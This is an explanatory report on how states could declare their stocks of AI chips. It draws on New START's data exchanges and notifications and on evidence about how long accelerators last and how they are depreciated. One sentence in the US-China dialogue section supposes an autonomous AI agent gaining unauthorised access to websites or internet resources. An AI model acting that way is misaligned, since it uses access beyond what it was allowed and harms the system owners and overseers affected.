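# AI chip turnover and the declaration of national computing capacity

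## What a compute declaration is and what makes it go out of date

A compute declaration is a state's formal statement to other states of the AI chips, or the computing capacity ("compute"), on its territory or under its control. AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The idea comes from arms control, where governments have long told each other, or an international inspectorate, how many missile launchers or how much nuclear material they hold. AI chips turn over much faster than launchers, which can stay in service for decades. The computing power of the world's installed AI chips has lately doubled in a year or less, so a total that is honest and complete on the day a government signs it can cover only half of what the country holds a year later.

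### What states tell each other, and why

Diplomats call an arrangement of this kind a confidence-building measure when its purpose is reassurance. States share information so that neither mistakes the other's ordinary activity for preparation to attack. Such a measure need not limit anything. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, for example, European and North American states agreed to announce large military manoeuvres in advance but remained free to hold them. A treaty that sets a ceiling also needs declarations, as a baseline for checking compliance. A list of chips exchanged for reassurance could serve as that baseline too, but a wrong figure may then amount to a violation.

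Nuclear agreements are the fullest precedent for what goes into such a list. Baker (2023) reviews them in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Non-proliferation treaties require states to declare the amount and location of all nuclear material on their territory, and international inspectors regularly check these declarations on site. Under some arms-limitation treaties between Washington and Moscow, each government reported the number, types and locations of all the weapons the treaty limited, and the other checked the reports with satellites and inspections. Under other treaties, the two governments exchanged no such reports and only monitored each other by satellite.

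Baker found no known major failure in the strongest of these systems. An earlier system concentrated on the facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Declarations of AI chips could be incomplete in the same way. They can also go out of date without any bad faith, which can look much the same from outside. If an inspector arrives eight months after the count and finds more chips than were declared, the state may have hidden some chips or acquired more since the count.

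### Why chips

An AI model is a file that anyone with access can copy, so there is little point in counting models. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, sets out the case for counting hardware instead. The brief is by independent scientists and carries no official UN position. Advanced AI needs a great deal of hardware, housed in large data centres that are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Suppliers can withhold hardware because it is physical, and inspectors can measure its operations per second, its memory or the connections between devices. Few firms are involved, and one of them, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. The Board lists the total number of AI chips in use among the things a verification system could track.

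The small number of chip makers probably matters most for declarations, because an outsider could compare a state's figure with the makers' deliveries. This works less well for a country that makes its own chips, since foreign sales records cover less of its total. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they could buy under licence, as China tried to develop its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

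The obvious objection to a compute declaration is secrecy, and the Board concedes that even basic facts such as location or computing capacity could reveal something strategically sensitive. Baker replies that states have made more sensitive disclosures before. Nearly all of them disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. These precedents show that secrecy does not always prevent disclosure, but not that governments would make the same concession for AI. Baker thought in 2023 that they were likely to tolerate only less burdensome verification for AI, because AI security ranked fairly low among their concerns.

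The phrase "on its territory or under its control" is also ambiguous when companies rent chips located in another country. AsiaOne also reported that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Rented chips like these could be counted twice if both governments declare them, or not at all if each leaves them to the other. A declaration needs a rule for which government counts them before counting starts.

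### No known declaration in force

As of early December 2026, no compute declaration between states is known to be in force. This is most certain for the United States and China, because the press covered their talks closely throughout the autumn. A quiet exchange between states with less computing capacity would be easier to miss.

The closest thing to a compute declaration is the dialogue on AI that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' wording, which provides for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI", but both terms refer to the same technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*,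 pointed out that it was unclear at the time what kinds of notifications each side would give the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Such a notification would report something an AI system did, but not how many chips the system's owner had.

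The November follow-up came no closer to an inventory. Before the leaders met in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The meeting produced an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions that involve AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance with even that understanding. The White House has a separate accord with American AI companies, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists dates for hiring external auditors and setting up internal controls, but the companies made those commitments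 to their own government.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the dialogue could serve as a confidence-building measure. According to VOA, he also thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can currently support. If he is right, chip declarations are unlikely soon.

### Stock, inflow and retirement

Suppose a country holds ten accelerators on 1 January. Those ten are its standing stock, meaning everything it holds on a given date. During the year four more arrive, three from abroad and one from a domestic factory; they are the year's inflow. One of the original chips burns out and a foreign buyer takes another. Both count as retirements, since the term covers any permanent removal from a country's stock by destruction, failure or export. On 31 December:

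stock at end = stock at start + inflow − retirements = 10 + 4 − 2 = 12

January's figure is now off by only two, although six chips entered or left the country during the year. Only eight of the ten chips declared in January are still there. If three had arrived and three had left, the total would have stayed at ten, and anyone comparing the two annual figures would have concluded that nothing had happened.

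A declaration also has to define which chips a country "holds". *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how much computing power the chip designers have sold. It aims to count chips once they are delivered and ready for installation, whether or not a data centre has switched them on. A government that counted only running chips would report a lower number for the same country on the same day.

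### One unit for unlike chips

A count treats every accelerator as equal, and they are far from equal. Epoch AI therefore converts them into H100-equivalents, or H100e. It takes the peak number of 8-bit operations that a chip can perform per second, divides it by the figure for one Nvidia H100, and multiplies by the number of chips:

capacity in H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ H100's)

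Google's newer TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. The H100 became the standard unit because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

If the ten-chip country started with ten H100s and the four chips it added were TPUv7s, it ends the year with eight H100s and four TPUv7s. Its capacity has risen from 10 H100e to 8 + (4 × 2.3) = 17.2 H100e. The government could truthfully report a growth factor (the number by which a stock is multiplied in a year) of 1.2 by counting chips or 1.72 by counting capacity.

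It could also report by vintage, with separate figures for each chip model or year of delivery. "Eight H100s and four TPUv7s" is longer than "17.2 H100e", but it lets the reader redo the conversion later with a different unit.

### Three ways to go out of date

A declaration that was accurate on its date can become inaccurate because new chips arrive, old chips leave, or its unit of measurement no longer reflects what the chips can do.

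Chips that arrive after a declaration make its total too low. If the stock grows by a factor of g each year, a total that is t years old covers a fraction 1/gᵗ of the actual stock. With g = 2, it covers about 71% after six months, half after a year and a quarter after two years. With g = 1.2, it would still cover 83% after a year.

Departures, by contrast, make the declared figure too high. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its estimates, reasoning that when deployments grow this quickly, older chips are a small part of the cumulative stock and losing some of them changes little. That seems a fair approximation for a national total in H100e while growth lasts, but it becomes less accurate if growth slows. It also does not help an inspector with a list of individual chips. A missing chip is a problem for the inspector however small its share of the total, because it may have failed,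 been scrapped, or gone to an undeclared site.

Problems with the unit are harder to notice, because the declared number can still be accurate. A bare count of chips loses its meaning whenever a more powerful chip comes onto the market. Using H100e fixes most of that, but Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy because it is based on paper specifications, and real performance can differ from them. The choice of 8-bit arithmetic could also go out of date, since Epoch AI chose that format because it understands it to be widely used now for both training and running models. Epoch AI adds that another format would give similar ratios between chips in most cases, so this may happen slowly.

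Better algorithms could make a declaration even more out of date. Baker notes in passing that a legal threshold set in computing power would ideally be updated over time, because algorithmic progress can lower the amount of computing that a dangerous model requires. A declared stock of chips has the same weakness, since a country with the same chips as last year may now be able to train a model that it couldn't train then.

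It helps to distinguish arrivals, departures and changes in what the unit means, because they need different remedies. More frequent reports deal with arrivals and departures, but even weekly reports don't fix a unit that has lost its meaning. The remedy for that is to revise the unit, or to declare chips by vintage and let others convert the figures.

### Three meanings of "lifespan"

How quickly chips leave a stock depends on how long they last, and arguments about that often run together three different quantities.

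Service life is the time from a chip's installation until its owner takes it out of use. Frontier life is the time from a chip design's release until a developer last uses that design to train one of the largest AI models. Depreciation life is the number of years over which a company chooses to spread a chip's cost in its accounts.

These need not end at the same time or in any particular order. An H100 may still be used to answer users' questions after the largest training runs have moved to newer designs, and its owner may or may not have written its cost down to zero by then.

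For declarations, service life is the closest guide to retirement, but the two can differ. A chip that its owner has unplugged and stored has reached the end of its service life, unless someone plugs it back in, but it remains in the national stock. An exported chip has left the stock but may still work abroad. Frontier life affects what a total means, because a large stock of chips that nobody would now choose for a leading model differs from an equally large stock of current ones. Depreciation life has no direct bearing on retirement or on what a total means, but it is the figure that companies publish, so people may be tempted to use it in place of the other two.

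### How often, and totals or changes

The government of the ten-chip country could declare its standing stock once a year. Other states could check that figure with a physical inventory, a count of the chips present, but between declarations they would be relying on an old number. The government could instead send a notification, a report made whenever the stock changes. Six chips moved, so other states would receive up to six notifications and could keep a running total.

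A running total carries forward any reporting error. If the government forgets to report the chip it exported, everyone else's ledger will show 13 chips instead of 12 until somebody counts them. Changes alone also aren't enough to work out the total, since a country with ten chips and a country with ten million could both report adding four and removing two.

Anyone designing a compute declaration still has to decide how often states must report for the figures to be useful when others read them, and whether states should report what they hold, what has arrived and left, or both.

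## New START: declaring launchers that stay in service for decades

The United States and Russia faced the same choice between reporting totals and reporting changes when they negotiated New START, the nuclear arms treaty they signed in April 2010. They chose both, for weapons whose numbers hardly change from year to year. The American B-52H bomber entered service in 1961, the Minuteman III missile in 1970 and the first Ohio-class missile submarine in 1981, and all three types are still in service. If every item in a stock lasts 50 years, the owner has to replace only about 2% a year to keep the total constant.

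### What counted, and from what moment

The treaty covered land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs), and heavy bombers. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (U.S. State Department, 2010) capped each side at 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. People usually call the 700 limit a limit on "deployed launchers" because each deployed missile has its own launcher.

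New START began counting each kind of weapon or launcher at a specific physical event. A missile counted from when it first left the factory, a silo from when its door was first installed and closed, a submarine's launch tubes from when the submarine was afloat, and a bomber from when its airframe first left the assembly building. Most of these events happen outdoors, where a satellite might see them. A compute declaration would need a similar rule. Epoch AI counts chips once they are ready for installation, which is workable for an estimate, but satellites can't observe that moment.

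The treaty also barred both governments from basing strategic weapons outside their own territory or transferring them to a third country, apart from existing arrangements such as the American supply of Trident missiles to Britain. Negotiators therefore did not have to decide who declares a weapon kept abroad. Companies routinely rent out chips across borders, so New START offers little guidance on who should declare them.

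New START counted every deployed missile as one, whatever its size or age, and let either side replace old missiles with new ones, so the count could stay the same while the missiles became more powerful. A count of chips has the same weakness. It mattered less for missiles, because a new missile is rarely several times as powerful as the one it replaces, and because the parties counted warheads separately. START, the 1991 treaty on which New START built, had assigned each type of launcher a fixed number of warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, this gave an upper limit on deployed warheads but not necessarily an actual count. H100e is similar, in that it measures what a chip can do on paper. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, though it still treated every deployed bomber as carrying one.

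### Six-monthly totals and a running flow of notices

The parties first exchanged data for 5 February 2011, the day the treaty took effect, and had 45 days to send it. After that, each had to send the other an update no later than 30 days after the end of every six-month period, a rule that the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) quotes. The updates gave figures for 1 March and 1 September and could arrive as late as the end of those months, so a government that relied on them alone would at times have had figures that were seven months old.

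The updates went into a database of the weapons' numbers, types and locations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. The database also held a unique identifier for each missile and bomber, a production number that the owner applied to it. Either government could publish the totals, but the treaty barred it from publishing identifiers or site coordinates unless both agreed. A similar arrangement would partly answer the secrecy objection to compute declarations, since a government could tell a rival where its chips are without telling everyone else.

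Between updates, each side had to notify the other within five days of any change in the data. The deadline came from START, as the U.S. State Department's *Notification Protocol* shows, and New START's Protocol kept it. Both sides sent these notices on standard forms through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, the government offices that handle such messages. For example, the U.S. Defense Department form for transferring an item to or from another country has fields for the type, the number of items, their identifiers, the date and the place.

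In the treaty's first year the two sides exchanged 1,800 notifications, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, and by 1 February 2023 the official total had reached 25,449, an average of nearly six a day. Many of these had nothing to do with the size of the stock. For instance, each side reported when one of its heavy bombers spent more than 24 hours outside its home country. Even with a stock this stable, each government wanted to know where individual weapons were and what condition they were in, and the six-monthly totals didn't include that information.

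Inspections checked the reports against real objects. Each side could make up to 18 a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites, such as storage and elimination facilities. At a missile or submarine base, the hosts stated how many warheads were on each deployed missile, and the inspectors picked one missile and checked its warhead count. These were spot checks of at most ten missiles a year, unlike the full counts used in nuclear material accounting. The State Department argues that the risk of getting caught discourages false declarations.

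The notices left fewer innocent explanations for any discrepancy these checks found. Under a five-day reporting rule for chips, only purchases in the previous five days could innocently explain why an inspector found more chips than the record showed.

### One missile from factory to removal

For missiles that a country stores and moves in stages, the treaty treats the first stage as the missile. A Trident II, the missile that American submarines carry, therefore starts to count when its first stage leaves the production facility. The database lists it as a non-deployed missile, with an identifier and a location. The navy may keep the missile only at certain kinds of site, and a trip between them may take no more than 30 days.

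When a crew loads the missile into a submarine, the missile becomes deployed, and the United States has five days to report the change. The warhead total rises by the number of warheads the missile carries. The next update, on 1 March or 1 September, lists the missile under its submarine base, where Russian inspectors may choose to inspect it. If the submarine later goes into long maintenance, the crew unloads the missile and the United States reports the change in another notice. The missile can move between deployed and non-deployed status for years without changing the number of missiles the United States owns.

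A missile eventually leaves the count by one of the recognised routes. The State Department reported that in 2024 the United States removed eight Trident II first stages, four by firing the motors on the ground and four by the treaty's elimination procedures. It also removed six Minuteman IIIs, three of them in test launches. Normally the United States would have had to notify Russia of each removal, and Russia could have checked it by satellite or inspection. But the United States had stopped sending these notices in June 2023, in response to Russia's suspension of the treaty.

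Launchers had their own procedures, under which a government could eliminate a silo by digging it out, blowing it up or filling it in, and the other side could check the result. A government could also convert a launcher so that it no longer held nuclear missiles, or refit a bomber for conventional weapons only. The United States removed the B-1B from the count by refitting it, and its air force kept flying the plane. In the treaty's first year, the United States held an exhibition to show the Russians that B-1Bs could no longer carry nuclear weapons.

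Conversion caused lasting arguments. The treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible, but Russia complained that it could not verify that converted American launchers would stay converted, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A country that unplugged its older chips and declared them retired could expect a similar complaint. Counting idle chips in the total avoids part of this problem.

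### How little the totals moved

*START Counting*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, lists 882 deployed American launchers and 521 Russian ones in the first exchange. The State Department then published a fact sheet after each update. The figures below for September 2011, September 2014 and September 2020 come from the 2011, 2015 and 2020 editions of the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms*. Russia's last figure also appears in TASS's *Russia, US exchanged weapons counts under New START Treaty in September* (2022).

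| Date of the figures | US deployed launchers | Russian deployed launchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 February 2011 | 882 | 521 |
| 1 September 2011 | 822 | 516 |
| 1 September 2014 | 794 | 528 |
| 1 September 2020 | 675 | 510 |
| 1 September 2021 | 665 | 527 |
| 1 March 2022 | 686 | 526 |
| 1 September 2022 | 659 | 540 |

The first and last rows are 11.6 years apart, which gives these average yearly changes:

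United States: (659 ÷ 882)^(1/11.6) − 1 ≈ −2.5%

Russia: (540 ÷ 521)^(1/11.6) − 1 ≈ +0.3%

Even the American figure overstates how fast such a stock changes when no cuts are required, because the United States had to get below 700 by February 2018. From September 2020 to September 2022, its total fell by only about 1.2% a year. A stock of computing capacity that doubles every year changes by as large a factor in five months as the American total did over the full 11.6 years.

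Launcher totals also changed within the year, which the averages don't show. The American total rose by 21 in the six months to March 2022 and fell by 27 in the next six, a net drop of six between the two Septembers. Submarine maintenance could explain swings of this size, since an Ohio-class submarine carries 20 missiles. Warhead counts changed faster than launcher counts. Russia's declared warheads rose 5%, from 1,474 to 1,549, between March and September 2022, while its deployed launchers rose by under 3%.

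### Reporting only the larger changes

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) of 1990 used a different mix of regular exchanges and notifications. It limited tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, and its members exchanged data on their holdings each December, with figures valid for 1 January. Between exchanges, a state had five days to report if a military unit's holdings in any of these categories had changed by 10% or more since the last annual exchange. The report had to give the unit's actual holdings after the change.

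The 10% threshold applied to each brigade, regiment or similar unit, not to the whole country. Moving tanks from one brigade to another could trigger two reports while the national total stayed the same. The equivalent for chips would be a threshold for each data centre, which would cover large movements inside a country as well as large purchases.

With a percentage trigger, states report more often when their totals change faster. If New START had used a 10% trigger for national totals, the American launcher count, at its average rate of change, would have set it off about once every four years. A chip stock that doubles every year would set it off about every seven weeks. If no report comes, other states that trust the reporting state can infer that the change is still below 10%. Under a purely annual exchange, they learn nothing from the absence of a report until the next one is due.

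### How long the last figures stayed usable

Under New START, inspections stopped before notifications did. The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* lists 328 inspections and 19,852 notifications. By February 2023 the parties had exchanged about 5,600 more notifications, but the number of inspections was still 328. For nearly three years, neither side could check the other's notifications through on-site inspections.

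Russia also stopped sending data and notifications on 28 February 2023, when it notified Washington that it was suspending the treaty. The United States withheld its detailed update for 1 March and stopped most notifications on 1 June. It kept announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, according to the U.S. State Department (2023). Moscow could still have learned from those announcements when the United States used up a missile in a test, but they did not cover new missiles. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Moscow would stay within the treaty's limits anyway.

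Russia's last declared figures, for September 2022, stayed useful for longer on some questions than on others. Russia had 540 deployed launchers, 160 below the limit of 700. Even if that summer's rise of 14 had been repeated every six months, Russia would have needed more than five years to reach the limit. The figure was therefore still good evidence, well after 2022, that Russia was under the launcher limit.

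The warhead figure from the same day was 1,549, one below the limit, but almost immediately it was no longer enough to judge compliance. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States could not determine in its report on 2022 that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout the year, though it thought Russia was probably below the limit at the end. The State Department's 2024 judgement was weaker still. It had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits, but thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. It added that renewed inspections, updates and notices would have reduced but not eliminated this uncertainty.

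The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, after the parties had already used the extension of up to five years that its text allowed. No successor is known to be in force, and the last figures the two sides exchanged are now more than four years old. People keep using old figures when nothing newer exists. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*, last reviewed in January 2025, still gave Russia's totals for March 2022. At Russia's average rate of change, its September 2022 launcher total would be off by little more than 1% today, though that average comes from years when the treaty was in force. If computing capacity had doubled every year, a total of the same age would cover about 5% of the actual stock.

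## How long AI accelerators last, and the dispute over depreciation

Writers on AI often say that accelerators last one to three years. If they last three, an owner would have to replace a third of them each year to keep the number constant, compared with about 2% for missiles that last 50 years. At that rate, a list of the individual chips in a country would be mostly wrong within two years.

The support for that figure is weak. The best physical evidence suggests most accelerators can work for six years or more, although owners may have good reasons to replace them earlier.

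### Where "one to three years" comes from

Mihir Kshirsagar gave the figure in *Lifespan of AI Chips* in October 2025 and wrote that technical analyses had converged on it. Kshirsagar directs the technology policy clinic at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). His evidence on physical wear was the opinion of an unnamed Google architect about graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of accelerator that Nvidia makes. The architect thought that GPUs in use 60–70% of the time last one to two years, or three at most, because of heat and electrical stress.

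The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced the claim that these chips last at most three years. The news site Tom's Hardware had taken it from a tweet by an anonymous investor called Tech Fund. The tweet showed a screenshot in which an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Google said "I think the lifespan will be three years at most". Goedecke infers that the screenshot came from Tegus, a firm that pays industry insiders to answer technical questions, because some of the investor's similar screenshots from around October 2024 did. He points out that these insiders get more work if they sound sure of themselves.

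The architect may well have known about Google's data centres, but the quotation includes no failure rate or number of chips, so nobody can check it. It also fits poorly with Google's public claim, cited by Goedecke, that it has eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilisation.

### What the Llama 3 interruptions measure

Meta published actual counts in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its paper on the training of its Llama 3 models. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, Meta's engineers attributed 148 interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. Scaled up to a full year, that gives:

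(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 0.09, or 9% a year

An interruption means only that the training job stopped, so the figure doesn't show that 9% of H100s fail permanently each year. Because the chips in such a job work in step, a fault in one can halt all the others. The engineers may then replace the faulty chip, or restart it and carry on. One unreliable chip can also cause several interruptions.

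*Story of Two GPUs* (2025) suggests that many GPU errors are minor. It covers Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 206 servers that use Nvidia's Ampere generation of GPUs, which includes the A100 and preceded the H100. When a GPU had an error that needed a reset, Delta's engineers reset the whole server, because resetting just one GPU meant reloading drivers and other software. GPUs spent a total of only 320 GPU-hours in an error state, equal to about 13 days of one GPU's work. The longest-lasting 5% of errors accounted for 91% of that time.

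The Llama 3 figures don't support a maximum of three years, even on the exaggerated assumption that each of Meta's 220 interruptions destroyed a chip. If chips kept failing at that rate, about 9% a year, roughly 75% would survive after three years (0.91³) and 57% after six (0.91⁶), and it would take more than seven years to lose half of them.

The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that chips fail at a constant rate. Meta observed fairly new chips for less than two months, so its data can't show whether chips start to fail faster as they age.

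### Titan, a machine with records for nearly seven years

Much longer records exist for Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran from 2012 to 2019. Titan held 18,688 GPUs at a time, and *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analyses how long they lasted, covering more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation.

The researchers could follow individual chips because the records contain each GPU's serial number, position in the machine and time in service. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) describes the two kinds of failure in the records. A double-bit error is corruption of data in the GPU's memory that the hardware can detect but not repair. In an off-the-bus failure, the computer loses its connection to the GPU. Both were typical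 signs of failing resistors on the circuit board and often led the laboratory to replace the GPU.

Many GPUs were still working when the records ended or when somebody removed them, so we know only that they lasted at least that long. Ostrouchov and colleagues accounted for this with the Kaplan–Meier method. Each time a chip failed, they calculated what share of the chips running until then survived, and they multiplied these shares together.

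For example, suppose one of ten chips fails, so the share surviving is 9/10. The owner then removes four working chips for an upgrade, and one of the remaining five fails. The share surviving this second failure is 4/5, so the estimated survival is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. Counting two failures out of ten chips would give 80%, which is too high because it treats the four removed chips as if they had lasted to the end.

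The method assumes that the removed chips were no more likely to fail than the ones that stayed. If Oak Ridge's engineers removed the GPUs that looked weakest, true survival would be lower than the estimate. According to Goedecke, the study tries to account for replacements made before a failure.

Goedecke also read survival rates off one of the study's charts. Each Titan cabinet had three cages of GPUs stacked vertically, with cold air entering from below. In the bottom cage, over 95% of GPUs survived three years. After six years, survival was above 90% in the lowest positions within that cage and above 60% in the highest.

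These figures are for the best-cooled third of the machine. *SSH-Net* (2026), a newer analysis of the same records, finds lower survival in the top cage than in the bottom one for both kinds of failure. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* also gives heat as the main explanation, and closely links reliability to details of the cooling system and the laboratory's job scheduling.

Min and colleagues report a worse figure for the whole machine. Of the 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016, 4,220 (22%) had one of the two failures while under observation. Off-the-bus failures were most common at around 3.5 years. Double-bit errors peaked near that age and again later. A fleet with few failures after three years may therefore be about to enter its worst period, and most of the world's H100s are only now reaching that age.

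Still, dividing 4,220 failures by roughly 100,000 GPU-years gives a failure rate of only about 4% a year. The rate for the pre-2016 GPUs alone would be somewhat higher, since they had nearly all the failures but only part of the running time.

Titan also shows that a constant total can hide heavy turnover. The records cover more than 30,000 GPUs, but the machine had room for only 18,688, so more than 11,000 must have been removed before the end. Recorded failures account for little more than 4,000 of these. The laboratory apparently removed the other 7,000 or so without recording either type of failure, many of them probably during a repair campaign on the circuit boards. If Oak Ridge had declared its GPU count every January, it would have reported 18,688 each time, even though a list of serial numbers from 2012 would have been badly out of date by 2019.

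### Chips that are still running

Titan's GPUs did scientific computing and drew less power than today's accelerators, so newer chips might wear out faster. Goedecke accepts this but gives several examples that suggest otherwise. In February 2026, the head of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, said the company had never retired an A100 server. Nvidia made A100s from 2020 to 2024, so the oldest of these servers were probably more than five years old by then.

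However, the AWS statement is about servers, and technicians can replace a failed GPU without retiring the server. Goedecke adds that Amazon might have a large backlog of unused A100s to swap in. Summit, the supercomputer that succeeded Titan, ran more than 27,000 of Nvidia's V100s from 2018 to 2024, and Goedecke found no sign that Oak Ridge had to buy a second set. That is some evidence that the chips lasted, but most people outside the laboratory might not have heard about gradual replacements.

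Microsoft scheduled its cloud rental machines with Nvidia K80, P100 and P40 chips for retirement in August and September 2023, seven to nine years after those designs came out. Individual chips may have served for less time, because Microsoft may not have bought them in their first year.

All of these machines were shut down before their chips wore out. Oak Ridge could have kept Titan running, but by Goedecke's account it made more sense to spend the money and maintenance effort on newer hardware. Service life is therefore hard to predict from engineering alone. Physical failure sets an upper limit, but within it the owner decides when to retire a chip, based on how else the space, electricity and money could be used.

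### How long a design stays at the frontier

Developers stop using a chip for their largest models long before it breaks. Epoch AI has measured the frontier life of chip designs by combining its datasets on notable AI models and AI hardware. It defines a frontier model as one of the ten largest by training compute when published. A chip design's frontier life runs from its release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it.

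Epoch AI excluded any design that a developer had used for a frontier model published in the previous seven months, because a design still in use has no end date yet. It chose this cutoff because 95% of the gaps between successive frontier models on the same modern design were seven months or less.

The five remaining designs, from the V100 onwards, had a median frontier life of 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. Seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years, but Epoch AI considers them a poorer guide because developers at that time spread their work over many kinds of chip. Developers trained about two frontier models on each older design, compared with about nine on each of the V100 and later designs.

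Five is a very small sample, and leaving out the designs still in use probably biases the median downwards. A design that had been training frontier models for five years and was still in use would be the longest-lived, but the calculation would exclude it. The Titan researchers avoided this problem by including the surviving GPUs. There is also a smaller upward bias, because developers often publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it, so the last real use comes a little earlier than the date Epoch AI uses.

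The result also depends on which models are included. When Epoch AI included all notable models, not just the ten largest, its sample contained nine chip designs from the V100 onwards. Their median life fell to 2.1 years, and the range widened to 0.3 to 6.5 years. The median fell mainly because the wider group includes unpopular chips that developers used only briefly.

Frontier life is much easier to use in a declaration than service life because it is counted from the design's release. A reader who sees "50,000 A100s" in a declaration by vintage can work out the design's age without knowing when anyone installed the chips. A chip that arrives two years after its design's release has, at the median, just under two years left at the frontier.

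The end of a chip's frontier life is weak evidence that the chip has left the country. Epoch AI treats the A100 as finished at the frontier, but Amazon was still running its A100 servers in February 2026.

### One chip's cost over three years and over six

The public argument about chip lifespans is mostly about depreciation. Shivaram Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, explains it with a chip that costs $40,000. Rajgopal is an accounting professor at Columbia University. If the company charges the same amount every year, the annual expense is:

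over three years: $40,000 ÷ 3 ≈ $13,333

over six years: $40,000 ÷ 6 ≈ $6,667

For the first three years, the longer life adds $6,667 a year to the company's profit before tax. In the next three it subtracts the same amount, because a company that used the three-year life would have no depreciation left to charge. The total expense is $40,000 either way.

For a company that buys the same number of chips every year, the choice between a three-year and a six-year life eventually stops affecting annual depreciation expense. If it buys one $40,000 chip a year, it eventually depreciates either three chips at $13,333 each or six at $6,667 each, and both come to $40,000 a year. The difference is large when purchases are growing, which is why the dispute broke out during a building boom. If the company buys one chip in the first year, two in the second and four in the third, its third-year expense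 is about $93,000 with a three-year life and $47,000 with a six-year life.

The big technology companies have lengthened their depreciation lives since 2020. The lives in the table come from three sources: Slashdot's *The Accounting Uproar Over How Fast an AI Chip Depreciates*, which summarises a news report from December 2025; SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025); and a Substack essay by Patrick Feeley. These lives cover servers and often network equipment, not just AI chips.

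| Company | Depreciation life in 2020 | Depreciation life in 2025 | Effect of the latest change on profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | as little as 3 years | 5.5 years for most equipment | added $2.59 billion in 2025 |
| Alphabet | 3 years | 6 years | raised it |
| Microsoft | 3 years | 6 years | raised it |
| Amazon | 4 years, up from 3 before January | 5 years for some equipment, down from 6 | lowered it |

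In January 2025, Meta raised the assumed useful life of its servers to 5.5 years, from the four to five years it had used before. The accounting change did not alter the servers Meta owned. According to Feeley, Meta said in its annual report that the change cut 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion, and it increased net income by about $1.00 per share.

Amazon made its cut in the same month and cited the pace of AI development. Both companies now expect about five years of use, and their estimates are only half a year apart. Feeley finds it telling that two such experienced companies came to opposite conclusions about similar equipment, but it would be fairer to say that they moved in opposite directions from different starting points.

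### Burry's $176 billion

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, thinks five or six years is too long. He argues that Nvidia releases better chips so quickly that a chip's economic life is more like two or three years. If he is right, companies that spread the cost over five or six years are reporting too little expense and too much profit. Rajgopal reports Burry's estimate that the largest companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 through 2028.

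Fortune (2026) reported a similar argument from an analyst named Brightman. He defines a chip as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its running costs, its yearly depreciation and the cost of the capital invested in it. He cited figures showing that an H100 made a profit of $36,000 in its second year but lost over $4,400 in its fourth, and concluded that AI hardware loses its value over about three years.

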